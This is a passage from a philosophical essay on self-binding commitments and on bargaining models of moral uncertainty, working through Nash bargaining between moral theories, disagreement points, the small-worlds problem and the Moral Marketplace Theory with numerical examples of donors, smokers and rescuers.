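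Schelling thought the law might lack a right to bind oneself, and he imagined ways to provide one. A smoker might give the police a standing warrant to search her home for cigarettes, or sign a contract from which she could not release the other party. He also saw risks. The wrong self might get to the lawyer first. The smoker might later learn that she was terminally ill and might as well enjoy her cigarettes. Employers and courts might demand "voluntary" vows, much as a Los Angeles judge had offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. He recommended cautious experiments and expected a sensible legal philosophy to take years or generations to develop.

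The moral question troubled him more. He begins the 1982 lecture with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which a whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg and the ship's blacksmith approaches to sear the stump with a red-hot iron. Ahab understands the danger of leaving the wound open, but he begs the men, in clear language, not to burn him. Three sailors hold him down anyway, and he later shows no sign of resenting it.

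Schelling first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he questioned whether his thanks would prove they had done the right thing. He might also have thanked them for torturing someone else to save his life, and they might still have been wrong to do it. By the time he thanks them, his life has been saved and he no longer feels the iron. Suppose the sailors then tell him that his other leg is infected and needs the same treatment. Would he take back his thanks, in case they thought he wanted it done again?

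Asking him beforehand is no better. Schelling could say without fear that he would choose the iron, but only because nobody was about to burn him. He tried to decide whether survival was worth an hour of extreme pain and concluded that he couldn't, because he had no common unit for the Ahab who suffers and the Ahab who survives. Many economists give the same reason for refusing to compare one person's utility with another's. He admitted that he was simply taking sides, and that he kept to his side by no longer trying to compare the two.

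In another of Schelling's examples, the comparison is easier because a friend only has to weigh pain against more pain. A man must endure five minutes of intense pain, followed by 25 more unless he presses a button. If he presses it, the procedure starts again the next day, and it repeats daily until he endures all 30 minutes without a break. Schelling suspects that most people would press the button every day forever. He would want a friend to disconnect it, and he expects that even in the middle of the pain he would disconnect it himself if he could. Someone who always stops after five minutes will have suffered more by the seventh day than if he had held out on the first. If Schelling is right about what he would do, the suffering self wants the same help as the self who planned ahead, unlike Ahab, who wanted the sailors to let go as the iron came towards him.

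Schelling also considers a patient who can't have an anaesthetic. She signs a request, in front of witnesses, that the surgeons carry on however much she begs them to stop. He expects them to comply, and he can imagine them immobilising her head so that she can't beg. They run little risk, because the self who signed will be back in charge by the time anyone could complain. That explains why the surgeons would feel safe following the earlier request, but it doesn't show that they would be right to follow it.

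No such self comes back when the request is to die. Schelling describes a patient who pleads for death at night, is relieved at midday that nobody took the plea seriously, and pleads again the next night. The night self may be in agony that the day self has forgotten, or in a gloom that will lift at dawn. But perhaps both selves are authentic, like conjoined twins who must live or die together but don't share their pain. If so, the helper can't just find out which self is real. She has to deal fairly with two selves who want opposite things. She could try to maximise their joint welfare, but neither self cares about that.

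The way a case is described can affect which wish people side with. Schelling found that when he spoke of a wish to live at one time and a wish to die at another, his listeners tended to side with the wish to live. But one can often describe the same patient as wanting to be dead and dreading the act of dying. The patient then seems more like Ahab, and the helper who ignores the plea for life seems more like the sailors.

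Helpers have interests too, and even a friend who sincerely tries to work out what someone else wants can easily settle on an answer that suits her. Schelling, who had stopped smoking by the time of the lecture, preferred that the people near him not smoke. The family of a dying patient may be exhausted, and the patient may ask for death only to spare them.

Yudkowsky's test of what a person would want if she knew more handles some of these cases well. If the smoker learns in the afternoon that she is terminally ill, she probably wouldn't have wanted the promise at breakfast had she known, so her friend should hand over the cigarettes. Pain is harder to classify. The patient who screams for the surgeons to stop can say that she had no idea what it would be like when she signed the request. In one sense she now knows more, but she may also have lost the ability to think beyond the next minute.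 With her earlier judgment and her new knowledge together, she might still want the surgeons to continue.

The smoker who begs at nine has less to reveal, because she had already lived through hundreds of such evenings when she made her request. This is a good reason for the friend to keep the promise. But Schelling thought that people remember discomfort badly, and that it is easy to be brave when the danger is remote. At breakfast she may remember that she wanted a cigarette the night before without remembering how much.

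## The uncertain donor: Nash bargaining between moral theories in one mind

The smoker's two selves take turns, but someone who is unsure which moral theory is true can consider all her theories at once. She can also say how likely she thinks each one is to be true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use these probabilities as bargaining weights, which lets them calculate the terms of a bargain that earlier writers had described only loosely.

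### From a parliament to a formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first described the internal parliament in 2006. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, explained that we can't simply treat doubt about morality like doubt about the weather and maximise expected utility, because many moral theories deny that we should always do that. He and Toby Ord developed the parliament as an alternative, in which delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. Suppose someone gives 90% of her credence to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which tells her to bring about as much welfare as possible. Bostrom expects her to live mostly for herself but to donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival, since the utilitarian delegates would trade away nearly everything else for that.

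Under ordinary majority voting, though, the egoists would have no reason to trade. Bostrom and Ord therefore imagine that the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a party with 90% of the seats then has a reason to offer concessions to the other 10%. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw. Newberry and Ord favour this system, which they call proportional chances voting. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the theorist can stipulate that these imaginary delegates don't.

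Bostrom admitted that the model was "imprecise and under-determined". He had no rule for setting the agenda, and he wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but had not defined it. Voting can also produce cycles. Suppose a person finds three theories equally plausible. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two-thirds of her delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so what she should do depends on which pair she faces.

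In a 2014 LessWrong discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, contributors tried to make the proposal exact. One suggested replacing the vote with Nash's bargaining solution, but immediately saw that the model had no natural disagreement point.

### The weighted Nash solution

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the players are the theories in which a person has some credence. Each theory *i* has a utility function *u*ᵢ, which measures how choiceworthy it considers each option, and a weight *p*ᵢ, which is her credence in it. The options include lotteries over other options. The theories must rank lotteries by expected utility, which excludes, for example, a theory that judges every gamble by its worst possible result. If *d*ᵢ is theory *i*'s utility at the disagreement point, the person should choose the option *a* that maximises

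(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ(*a*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ

The symbol ^ means "to the power of". Maximising this product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so an improvement counts for more when it goes to a theory that has gained little so far.

Suppose a donor is torn between two theories and has two charities to choose from, one favoured by each. If the disagreement point gives each theory the worst result available, the formula recommends a lottery in which each charity's chance equals her credence in the theory behind it. Now add a third charity that both theories consider nearly as good as their favourite:

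- Charity A is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second.
- Charity B is worth 0.7 to both.
- Charity C is worth 0 to the first theory and 1 to the second.

With the disagreement point at zero for both theories, the formula selects charity B with certainty whenever her credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. At equal credences, for instance, B's weighted product is 0.7, while a coin toss between A and C scores 0.5. Outside that range, the formula selects a lottery between B and the likelier theory's favourite. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, she should give B a two-thirds chance and A a one-third chance.

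### Choosing the disagreement point

Nothing obliges the donor to start from zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the point from which the theories measure their gains:

- the worst level available to each theory, either among all the options or only among those on the Pareto frontier;
- the random-dictator point, which is the expected result of a lottery that gives each theory its favourite option with probability equal to the person's credence in it;
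- a default from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

By their own account, no fact about the person seems to settle which of these is correct, and the choice can matter a good deal, as the chances of the compromise charity show when the same donor starts from different points. (Whatever probability remains goes to charity A. The default in the last row is an invented one, worth 0.5 to the first theory and 0 to the second.)

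| Disagreement point | Chance of B at 50% credence in the first theory | Chance of B at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst available levels | 100% | 67% |
| Random-dictator point | 100% | 36% |
| Outside default | 83% | 33% |

If bargaining starts from the random-dictator point, the donor's credences count twice, once in setting that point and again as exponents. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion thought that theories should have equal weight when bargaining starts from such a point, and that credences should serve as weights only when the starting point is neutral. In the example, equal exponents would raise the compromise's chance from 36% to 48%.

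The worst-level point has a peculiarity that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt bring out with Abdullah, who runs a grant programme. Suppose he divides his credence equally between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. They rate his four applications as follows:

| Application | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
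| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Without the last application, the worst levels are 10 and 0, and the disease programme wins with gains of 5 and 9. The migraine project, which would torment rats, is clearly not a serious contender, but including it lowers the first theory's worst level to −50. The disease programme's gains are then 65 and 9, with a product of 585, while the cash transfers' gains are 60 and 10, with a product of 600, so the cash transfers win instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by finding the worst levels only among options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the migraine project.

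Nash bargaining can rule out the dish that an informal parliament might choose for Kira's dinner. Newberry and Ord expect her delegates to settle on the lentil curry because none of them strongly objects to it. They offer this as a reasonable guess, since the story includes no utilities. But by the human-welfare view, which has 40% of her credence, the curry is the worst of the three dishes. If gains are measured from each view's worst option, that view gains nothing from the curry, so the Nash product is zero. Measuring gains from the random-dictator point also rules out the curry, because by the human-welfare view a 40% chance of pork pie is better than curry for certain.

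With some invented but plausible numbers, the formula picks the linguine with clams. Suppose each view's best dish scores 1 and its worst 0. Suppose also that the linguine scores 0.5 on the human-welfare view, the curry scores 0.9 on the view that also counts pigs, and the linguine scores 0.4 on the view that counts clams as well. The linguine then beats both other dishes and every lottery over the three. Newberry and Ord's reasoning relied on the premise that Kira's enjoyment matters less than slaughter. The Nash solution cannot use that premise, because it never compares the size of one theory's loss with another's.

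### Copies and extreme theories

That omission is also the model's main attraction. The donor doesn't have to say how many units of value on a theory of absolute duties equal one unit on a utilitarian theory, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can.

She also doesn't have to decide how finely to divide her theories. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, with the 90% split evenly among ten slightly different versions. If she followed the theory she found most plausible, she would become an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. In the Nash product, ten versions that agree about the options before her have the same influence as one theory with a weight of 0.9, because ten factors of *x*^0.09 multiply to *x*^0.9. This works only because the weights are shares of a fixed total. If every theory had an exponent of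 1, dividing utilitarianism into ten versions would multiply its influence by ten.

Because the units are arbitrary, large stakes alone can't make a theory dominate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is nearly sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, and she calculates that even a tiny chance of relieving so much suffering outweighs everything else she could do. So she devotes almost all her time and money to insects, though she believes the project is almost certainly worthless. If she had 1% credence in the insect theory and only two options, the Nash solution, with gains measured from each theory's worst option, would give the insect theory's preferred option a 1% chance of being chosen.

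Other disagreement points give the insect theory far more. Suppose common sense rates an ordinary charity at 1 and the insect charity at 0, while the insect theory rates them the other way round. Suppose also that failing to agree would be worth −110 by common sense and −0.1 by the insect theory. Measured from there, the common-sense theory gains 111 from the ordinary charity and 110 from the insect charity. The insect theory gains 0.1 from the ordinary charity and 1.1 from the insect charity, eleven times as much. The formula then gives everything to the insect charity, even though the donor has only 1% credence in the insect theory. Failing to agree is so bad by common sense that the common-sense theory has almost no bargaining power.

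Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether disagreement points like this arise in realistic cases. They are also not certain that fanaticism, the philosophers' term for deferring to improbable theories with huge stakes, is a mistake. But anyone who adopts the model to escape fanaticism has to choose the disagreement point with that aim in mind.

### Splitting the money or tossing for it

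Many donors who are unsure which of two causes matters more want to support both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of James, who can't decide between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. Suppose he has 60% credence in a theory that favours the first and 40% in one that favours the second, and that according to each theory, twice the money does twice the good. If gains are measured from the worst outcome under each theory, the Nash solution is to divide his budget 60–40, which is about what people in his position tend to want.

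The Nash formula scores the split the same as a lottery with a 60% chance of sending the whole budget to the poverty charity and a 40% chance of sending it all to the animal charity, because it uses only each theory's expected utility, which is the same in both cases. Yet few people drawn to splitting would be just as happy to stake everything on one draw. The formula makes James cautious about which theory is true but indifferent to ordinary risk. He would accept a plan with an even chance of triumph or disaster by every theory's standards as readily as a safe plan with the same expected values.

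One argument for the lottery is that if thousands of donors drew lots, their combined donations would still divide about 60–40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this confuses James's uncertainty with a problem of coordination between donors. Another difficulty arises if the animal charity wins the draw but he hasn't yet sent the money. If he treats this as a new decision, his options and credences are the same as before, so under the formula he should draw again. Like the resolution-keeper, he needs a way to hold himself to the result.

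This preference for lotteries also conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that someone who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either option and a coin toss over both. If James gave each theory 50%, sending everything to either charity would have a product of zero, but tossing a coin would have a product of 0.5, so he would prefer the toss to both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat the violation as an objection by itself, since every genuine alternative to maximising expected value must violate one of the theory's axioms. The violation is a more serious problem when a person faces several decisions.

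### One bargain or several

Jenny has two choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory, by which killing one is slightly better than letting two die but preventing extinction is far better than helping the homeless, and common-sense morality. The latter slightly favours the homeless but regards killing as much worse than letting die. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give each combination a pair of utilities, with the utilitarian one first:

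| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny settles everything in one bargain, the worst level on the Pareto frontier is −10 for both theories. Letting two die and giving to reduce extinction risk follows each theory on the question that is important under that theory. This option gives each theory a gain of 19 and wins easily. It would win at any credence in utilitarianism from 5% to 95%.

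If Jenny instead bargains over each choice separately, she has two options each time and the theories disagree, so she tosses a coin for each choice. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the average result is 0 for each theory, when both could have had 9. Killing matters far more than the donation according to common-sense morality, but the formula can't take this into account because a bargain about killing alone contains nothing to compare it with. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, a name from decision theory.

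*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) traces it to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that the person and each of her theories satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that she considers one prospect at least as good as another whenever all her theories do. It implies that her choices then maximise a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with the same weights every time. A single Nash bargain always maximises some such sum, but a series of them generally doesn't, because the implied weights change from one bargain to the next.

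Their numerical example fits a donor who finds two theories equally plausible and writes one cheque in spring and another in autumn. In spring, following either theory is worth 1 by that theory's standards. In autumn, following the first is worth 2 by its standards, and following the second is worth 1 by its own. If the theories bargain separately over each cheque, with a disagreement point of zero, each bargain results in a coin toss. Assuming the values add up over the year, the expected total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 by the first theory's standards and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 by the second's. Following the second theory in spring and the first in autumn would have given totals of 2 and 1, so bargaining twice loses half a unit of value by the first theory's standards and gains nothing by the second's.

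Hänni and Popper conclude that Nash bargaining is not a rational way to make more than one decision. Someone who thinks fairness between theories sometimes requires a lottery could reject the independence axiom and so avoid the theorem's conclusion. The waste is harder to defend, since the other arrangement would have been at least as good by the standards of both theories.

### Bargaining over what one can decide now

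The obvious remedy is a single bargain over all the donor's decisions, but in the extreme case the options would be complete plans for the rest of the donor's life, covering every contingency, and nobody could do the calculation. Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma with their parliament. Taking decisions one by one can produce a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory, while taking them all together gives no usable guidance. They recommend convening the parliament when that seems sensible, which is reasonable but not very informative.

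Kaczmarek and colleagues propose decisionism, the principle that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of her four combinations, so she should hold one bargain and choose the pair worth 9 to each theory. She can't decide on a plan for her whole life, so she needn't bargain over one. The size of the bargain then depends on what Jenny can decide on, so the modeller can't adjust it.

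The principle works well for Jenny but less well for the donor with two cheques. If she knows in spring that she will write the autumn cheque, she can decide on both together and avoid the loss. If an unexpected legacy pays for the autumn cheque, decisionism prescribes two separate bargains, and the loss returns. That might be excused as bad luck, but not if she foresaw the cheque and found it too complicated to plan for. In that case, a donor with the same credences, theories and money who was slightly better at planning would get different advice.

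Deciding on a plan also doesn't guarantee that Jenny will keep to it. Suppose she agrees to the joint bargain and first lets the two people die, as common-sense morality demands. If she then bargains over only what she can still decide, which is where to send the money, the new bargain tells her to toss a coin. Her utilities can be read as separate values for each choice, added together. On that reading, the utilitarian theory's expected utility is now −0.5, less than the 0 it would have had from two coin tosses at the outset, because it conceded the first choice without getting the agreed concession on the second. Decisionism therefore needs a further rule that earlier bargains remain binding, and such a rule looks like one of the resolutions that Ainslie's selves find hard to keep.

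Using the bargain to work out a person's extrapolated volition raises a more basic problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues are advising people with ordinary abilities, so they can reasonably limit the bargain to plans that such people can decide on. Jenny's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she reasoned better. A better reasoner can decide on longer plans, and each extension of the plan may change the terms of the bargain. As extrapolation improves Jenny's reasoning, the limit that makes the bargain manageable for the actual Jenny disappears, leaving the lifelong bargain that nobody can calculate.

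### A rival that adds instead of multiplying

Most philosophers who write about moral uncertainty would have the donor maximise expected choiceworthiness. She multiplies each theory's rating of an option by her credence in the theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Changing the units of one theory's ratings can change which option has the highest total, though not which has the highest Nash product, so she has to put the theories on a common scale first. She can normalise them by rescaling each theory's ratings so that every theory has the same distance between its best and worst options, or the same standard deviation.

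The sum normalised in this way often gives the same advice as the Nash solution. In the example with three charities, it also selects the compromise whenever the donor's credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, and it picks the linguine for Kira on the utilities suggested above. It can also lead Abdullah to the same mistake. If he equalises the distance between best and worst over all four applications, the migraine project shrinks the differences between the other three on the theory that counts animals, and the cash transfers overtake the disease programme. Excluding options that are not on the Pareto frontier again fixes the problem.

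The methods differ on splitting. When the donor's credence in the first theory rises to 0.8, the sum favours giving everything to charity A, while the Nash solution still gives the compromise a two-in-three chance. The sum would also have James, who has 60% credence in the theory that favours the poverty charity, give that charity his entire budget. Newberry and Ord regard this as a weakness. They picture two options that are each excellent by one theory and barely tolerable by the other, and think almost any middling option would be better. But if each extreme is worth 1 to one theory and 0 to the other, a middling option worth 0.4 to both can never have the highest total, whatever the credences or units.

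The Nash solution would choose that option over either extreme only if lotteries were unavailable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version allows lotteries, so it selects a coin toss between the extremes, which gives each theory an expected utility of 0.5. The solution therefore supports compromise less than it first appears to, because it depends on the balance of expected utilities, which a gamble can provide as well as a moderate option can.

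In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Their reasons were the problem of small worlds and the approach's indifference between splitting and gambling. In the version published in 2024, they treat the comparison with the normalised sum as an open question.

The more cautious verdict has good support, because the normalised sum can also have a small-worlds problem, as Kaczmarek and colleagues point out. If Jenny rescales her theories separately for each choice, each theory's preferred option gets 1 and the other 0. With equal credences, every option ties, and tossing her two coins would be just as good. To avoid this, she must fix the scales once, over a wide range of possible choices, and deciding which choices belong in that range is about as hard as choosing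 the limits of a bargain. The sum still has one advantage, which is that fixed scales make her later decisions consistent with one another. The Nash solution does not guarantee this even when its disagreement point stays the same, as the two cheques showed.

(Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a different bargain, in which each theory starts out owning a share of the donor's money.)

### Players without probabilities

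The smoker's craving and her wish to be healthy are desires, and nobody can have 60% credence in a desire, so the model loses its weights. Those weights affect the result, but they also prevent the modeller from changing it by redescribing the players. Suppose the craving gains in proportion to the number of evenings on which she smokes, and the wish for health gains in proportion to the rest. With equal weights and a disagreement point of zero, she smokes on half of her evenings. If the modeller then divides the craving into a desire for nicotine and a desire to have something to do with her hands, both of which favour smoking as often as possible, that side has two players and she smokes on two-thirds of her evenings. If the players were theories, the two halves would share the original credence and the result would stay the same.

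A modeller could give the desires weights that add up to 1, but would need a way to measure those weights. Weighting the desires by intensity requires comparing their units, which the Nash solution was supposed to avoid. Weighting them by how often each one wins would give more weight to the habit she is trying to break. She could assign the weights herself, but she would probably choose different ones at breakfast and at nine in the evening. The same difficulty arises for a generous person who also wants time to enjoy herself, unless she can say how much each motive should count.

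Credences can also be judged by standards outside the bargain. If the donor learns of a strong argument against one of her theories, she has a reason to lower its weight, and someone who helps her reason better can improve the weights without taking a side. The smoker, however, could not work out how much her craving ought to count by learning more about tobacco.

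## The donor who gives each moral theory a share of the budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt could find no fact about a donor that settles what happens if her moral theories fail to agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that she then spend a share of her money as each theory recommends. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, every theory the donor finds plausible has an imaginary representative, who owns a share of her resources equal to her credence in the theory. Representatives can spend their shares on anything the donor could, and they can sign contracts with one another. Since nobody has to sign, a contract must be at least as good for each of them as spending separately, which is the disagreement point. If several contracts meet that condition, the Nash solution determines which one they sign.

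### Splitting and trading

Jane is torn between donating to deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home. Suppose she has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming and 40% in the one that favours soup kitchens. Each theory has a representative who controls a matching share of her fortune. Neither representative has anything to offer the other, so one spends 60% of the money on pills and the other spends 40% on soup.

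The Nash model of the last section also gives 60–40 in simple cases like this, but its split can depend on how each theory treats risk. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, an earlier version of the same idea, Lloyd imagines that the theory with 60% credence is cautious and values a donation by its square root. For that theory, 36% of the money for certain is as good as a 60% chance of all of it. If the bargaining starts from a lottery, this caution weakens the theory's position, and its charity gets only about half the money. A representative who already owns 60% does not face this lottery, so her charity gets the full 60%.

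In another case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity that would exactly undo its work, or malaria nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to each, the two theories value the result as follows:

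total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*

anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

Each representative does better by funding her own favourite than by buying nets, whatever the other does. But if both fund their favourites, the donations cancel out and each theory gets 0. Ainslie's successive selves face the same trap. A contract to spend everything on nets is worth 3 to each theory and is the Nash solution.

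That contract depends on her credences being fairly even. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an informal sketch of the approach, suggested that the representative of a theory with nearly all the money might refuse to trade and accept the small amount of damage the other could do. But the formula still produces a deal when she has 80% credence in total utilitarianism. Separate spending is then worth 6 to the utilitarian representative and −6 to the anti-natalist one, so the utilitarian would refuse to put everything into nets, but both would gain if they stopped cancelling each other out. The Nash solution puts 56% of the money into fertility and 44% into nets, which is worth 6.9 to the utilitarian and −4.3 to the anti-natalist.

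The example also reveals a small flaw. Credence sets each theory's share of the budget, but every theory's gain from trade has the same exponent in the Nash product. If Jane divided anti-natalism into two identical versions with 10% credence each, it would count as two bargainers instead of one, and the fertility charity's share would fall from 56% to 52%. Using credences as exponents would prevent this, but credences would then count twice, in the budget shares and in the exponents.

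### Tickets instead of money

Many choices leave nothing to divide. In a flooded mine, 10 giraffes are trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in another, and a rescuer has enough bricks to block one shaft completely. She is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which the animals all count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for less than a giraffe, here a quarter as much. Kaczmarek and colleagues give these values:

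| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the two views would be absurd, since partly blocking both shafts kills all the animals. Each representative instead gets a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding what the rescuer does that equals her credence in the theory. With even credences, the lottery is worth 15 by Singer's view and 7.5 by Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so before the draw the representatives agree to do that whoever wins. (The case as described has 6 giraffes and 12 canaries surviving, which would make the compromise worth 18 and 9. It beats the lottery either way.)

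If her credence in Singer's view rises above 60%, the lottery is worth more than 16 by that view, and the view's representative will no longer accept a guaranteed compromise. At 80%, the Nash solution gives a 58% chance of blocking the canaries' shaft and a 42% chance of blocking neither shaft.

Lotteries are harder to accept when the representatives have nothing to trade. Suppose someone could stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man in front of it, and she has 10% credence in a moral theory that requires it. A lottery would give her a 10% chance of killing him, although she is 90% sure that doing so would be wrong. One of the three philosophers who devised this approach finds that result plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

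They therefore offer a variant in which the representatives bargain as if the draw will take place, but the person then does whatever had the best chance of winning. Under this variant, George is safe, and the rescuer with 80% credence in Singer's view blocks the canaries' shaft. The justification is that people consult such a theory to find out what to do, and they can't learn that from a lottery. Newberry and Ord use much the same device in their moral parliament.

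The variant gives up much of the proportionality that inspired the theory. Suppose Jane, with her original 60–40 credences, also has a van to give away each year and decides about each one separately. If she draws lots, the deworming programme will get, on average, six of every ten vans. Lloyd points out that drawing separately for each piece of a gift brings the result closer to a proportional split as the pieces become smaller and more numerous. If she always follows the most likely winner, the programme gets all ten vans, and a theory with 40% of her credence controls 40% of her cash but none of her vans.

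It can also leave every theory worse off. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that rules which avoid comparing value across theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices. One rule he criticises is My Favourite Option, which is to do whatever is most likely to be right. The likeliest-winner variant becomes that rule when the representatives have nothing to trade.

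For example, a donor might find three moral theories equally plausible and face three yes-or-no decisions. In each decision, "yes" is worth 5 to a different theory, and "no" is worth 1 to each of the other two. "No" is the most likely winner every time, and choosing it in all three decisions gives each theory a total of 2. Drawing lots gives each an expected total of 3, while choosing "yes" every time would give each 5. A single contract covering all three decisions would solve the problem, but only if the donor can decide on them together.

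### Why these shares?

Soon after Plant published his version, he faced the objection that it assumes what it should prove. A theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to determine how much influence each credence should bring, and dividing the money in proportion to credence settles much of that before the bargaining starts. Plant replied that giving 80% of one's resources to a theory one is 80% sure of seems natural, and more natural than giving it 80% of the "bargaining power", but he accepted that the best version of internal bargaining was an open question.

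Kaczmarek and colleagues rely on a comparison with a market. People in a market can trade only because they already own things, and what they own determines what happens if a deal falls through. Each theory's disagreement point is therefore its fair share of the person's resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast this with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method of looking for whichever disagreement point makes the resulting advice acceptable.

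The comparison explains why the theories need to own something, but not why they should own these amounts. Markets can work from any initial distribution of property, and people in politics have long disputed which distributions are fair. Kaczmarek and colleagues say they built their theory to fit the intuition that Jane should split her money, so her case can't count as evidence for it. They also present the nets and the mine as challenges that such a theory has to meet, so its sensible compromises there aren't independent evidence either.

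The objection also applies to the rival model, where the modeller stipulates that credences are the exponents. Ownership has the advantage of clear implications. A theory with 1% credence gets 1% of the money, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Someone with 10% credence in Singer's view that the rich should give away most of what they have can keep most of her savings, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness might require her to give nearly everything. Plant complains that under that rule a small part of a person can "bully" the rest if it cares enough.

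However, these are reasons to like the results, and the market comparison was meant to replace that kind of argument. The best independent support for the shares is that credences already add up to 1 and respond to evidence, but this support is lost when the shares belong to desires instead of moral theories.

### Dividing a person among her desires

Consider a doctor who has wanted to paint since she was a girl. She has 45 working hours a week, and hours are as easy to divide as money. To set up the marketplace, she has to decide how many of them each desire owns. Three ways of doing so give very different weeks:

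| Basis for the shares | What she goes by | Hours for painting | Hours for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt strength | She rates her wish to paint at 8 out of 10 and her wish to practise medicine at 4 | 30 | 15 |
| Past control | Medicine has taken 90% of her working time | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Equality | The number of desires | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Felt strength at least concerns what she wants now, and she could average her ratings over several months to reduce the influence of passing moods. But as with the smoker's craving, she would have to rate both desires on one scale. The bullying problem also returns, because a desire could get a larger share by making her miserable whenever she neglected it. Her interest in medicine may be a calm one that she rates low because she hardly notices it until she has to give it up.

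Past control is easier to observe, but a diary of the doctor's last ten years wouldn't show whether she did what she wanted or what her parents and her mortgage required. Lloyd rejects using the past to set the shares for moral theories. He says that if a donor has largely abandoned a theory, the "dead hand" of her past credences should not govern her, and he recalculates the shares from what she believes today. The doctor has even less reason to defer to the past, since ten years without painting could equally be a reason to give it more time now.

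Equal shares need no measurements, but they depend on how the doctor counts her desires, as equal weights did for the smoker. If she lists healing the sick, earning a good salary and pleasing her father as separate desires, medicine gets three-quarters of her week. Lloyd mentions a similar mistake among investors. Many put four-fifths of their savings into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four-fifths into stocks when offered the reverse.

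One could avoid dividing the doctor up. *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* (2018) treats a divided agent as a family whose members all evaluate the same bundle of goods, so no member has to own part of it. The members measure their gains from a single outside option, called the fair share, and the family maximises the product of those gains. But the doctor would then need a fallback that belongs to her as a whole, and the obvious one, her present working week, already favours medicine.

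Even if the doctor could settle the shares, she might not be able to use them, because nobody can be a surgeon for 15 hours a week and stay good at it. Lloyd considers a similar problem for Kathleen, who divides her credence between a theory that wants more climate researchers and one that wants more donations to global health. The climate theory's representative would like to buy the other representative's share of Kathleen's working hours with money. If research is a full-time job and the climate representative can't afford all the hours, Kathleen may do best to work full-time in software and divide her pay between the two causes. This works because money helps both causes, no matter who earns it or how. But the doctor wants to do the painting herself, so a share of a surgeon's salary won't satisfy that desire.

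Deciding whether to have a child is a harder case still. Suppose a woman's wish for a child has a 40% share and her wish for a life without children has 60%. If she treats this as a question about time, like Kathleen's career, 40% of her hours may not be enough to raise a child, and the other side may refuse to give up any of its hours, whatever it is offered. She would then have no child. If she treats it as a single choice, like the mine, she draws lots and has a 40% chance of having one. Under the likeliest-winner variant, she again has no child. Kaczmarek and colleagues would presumably treat this as a single choice too, since they treat the mine as one even though the bricks can be divided. But it is hard to believe that what she wants depends on whether somebody counts hours or outcomes.

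The shares would also change as she learned more, which gives every representative an interest in what she learns. Plant worried about a philanthropist with 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another who suspects that further study would leave her at 50–50. The representative of the 60% theory would oppose the study because it would expect to lose money. Lloyd replies with a donor who can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which of two equally plausible theories is true. Without the oracle, the representatives would settle on a compromise worth 900 to each. With it, the true theory gets 1,000, less the oracle's fee. Both representatives are certain that their own theory is true, so each expects to win and would agree to any fee below 100.

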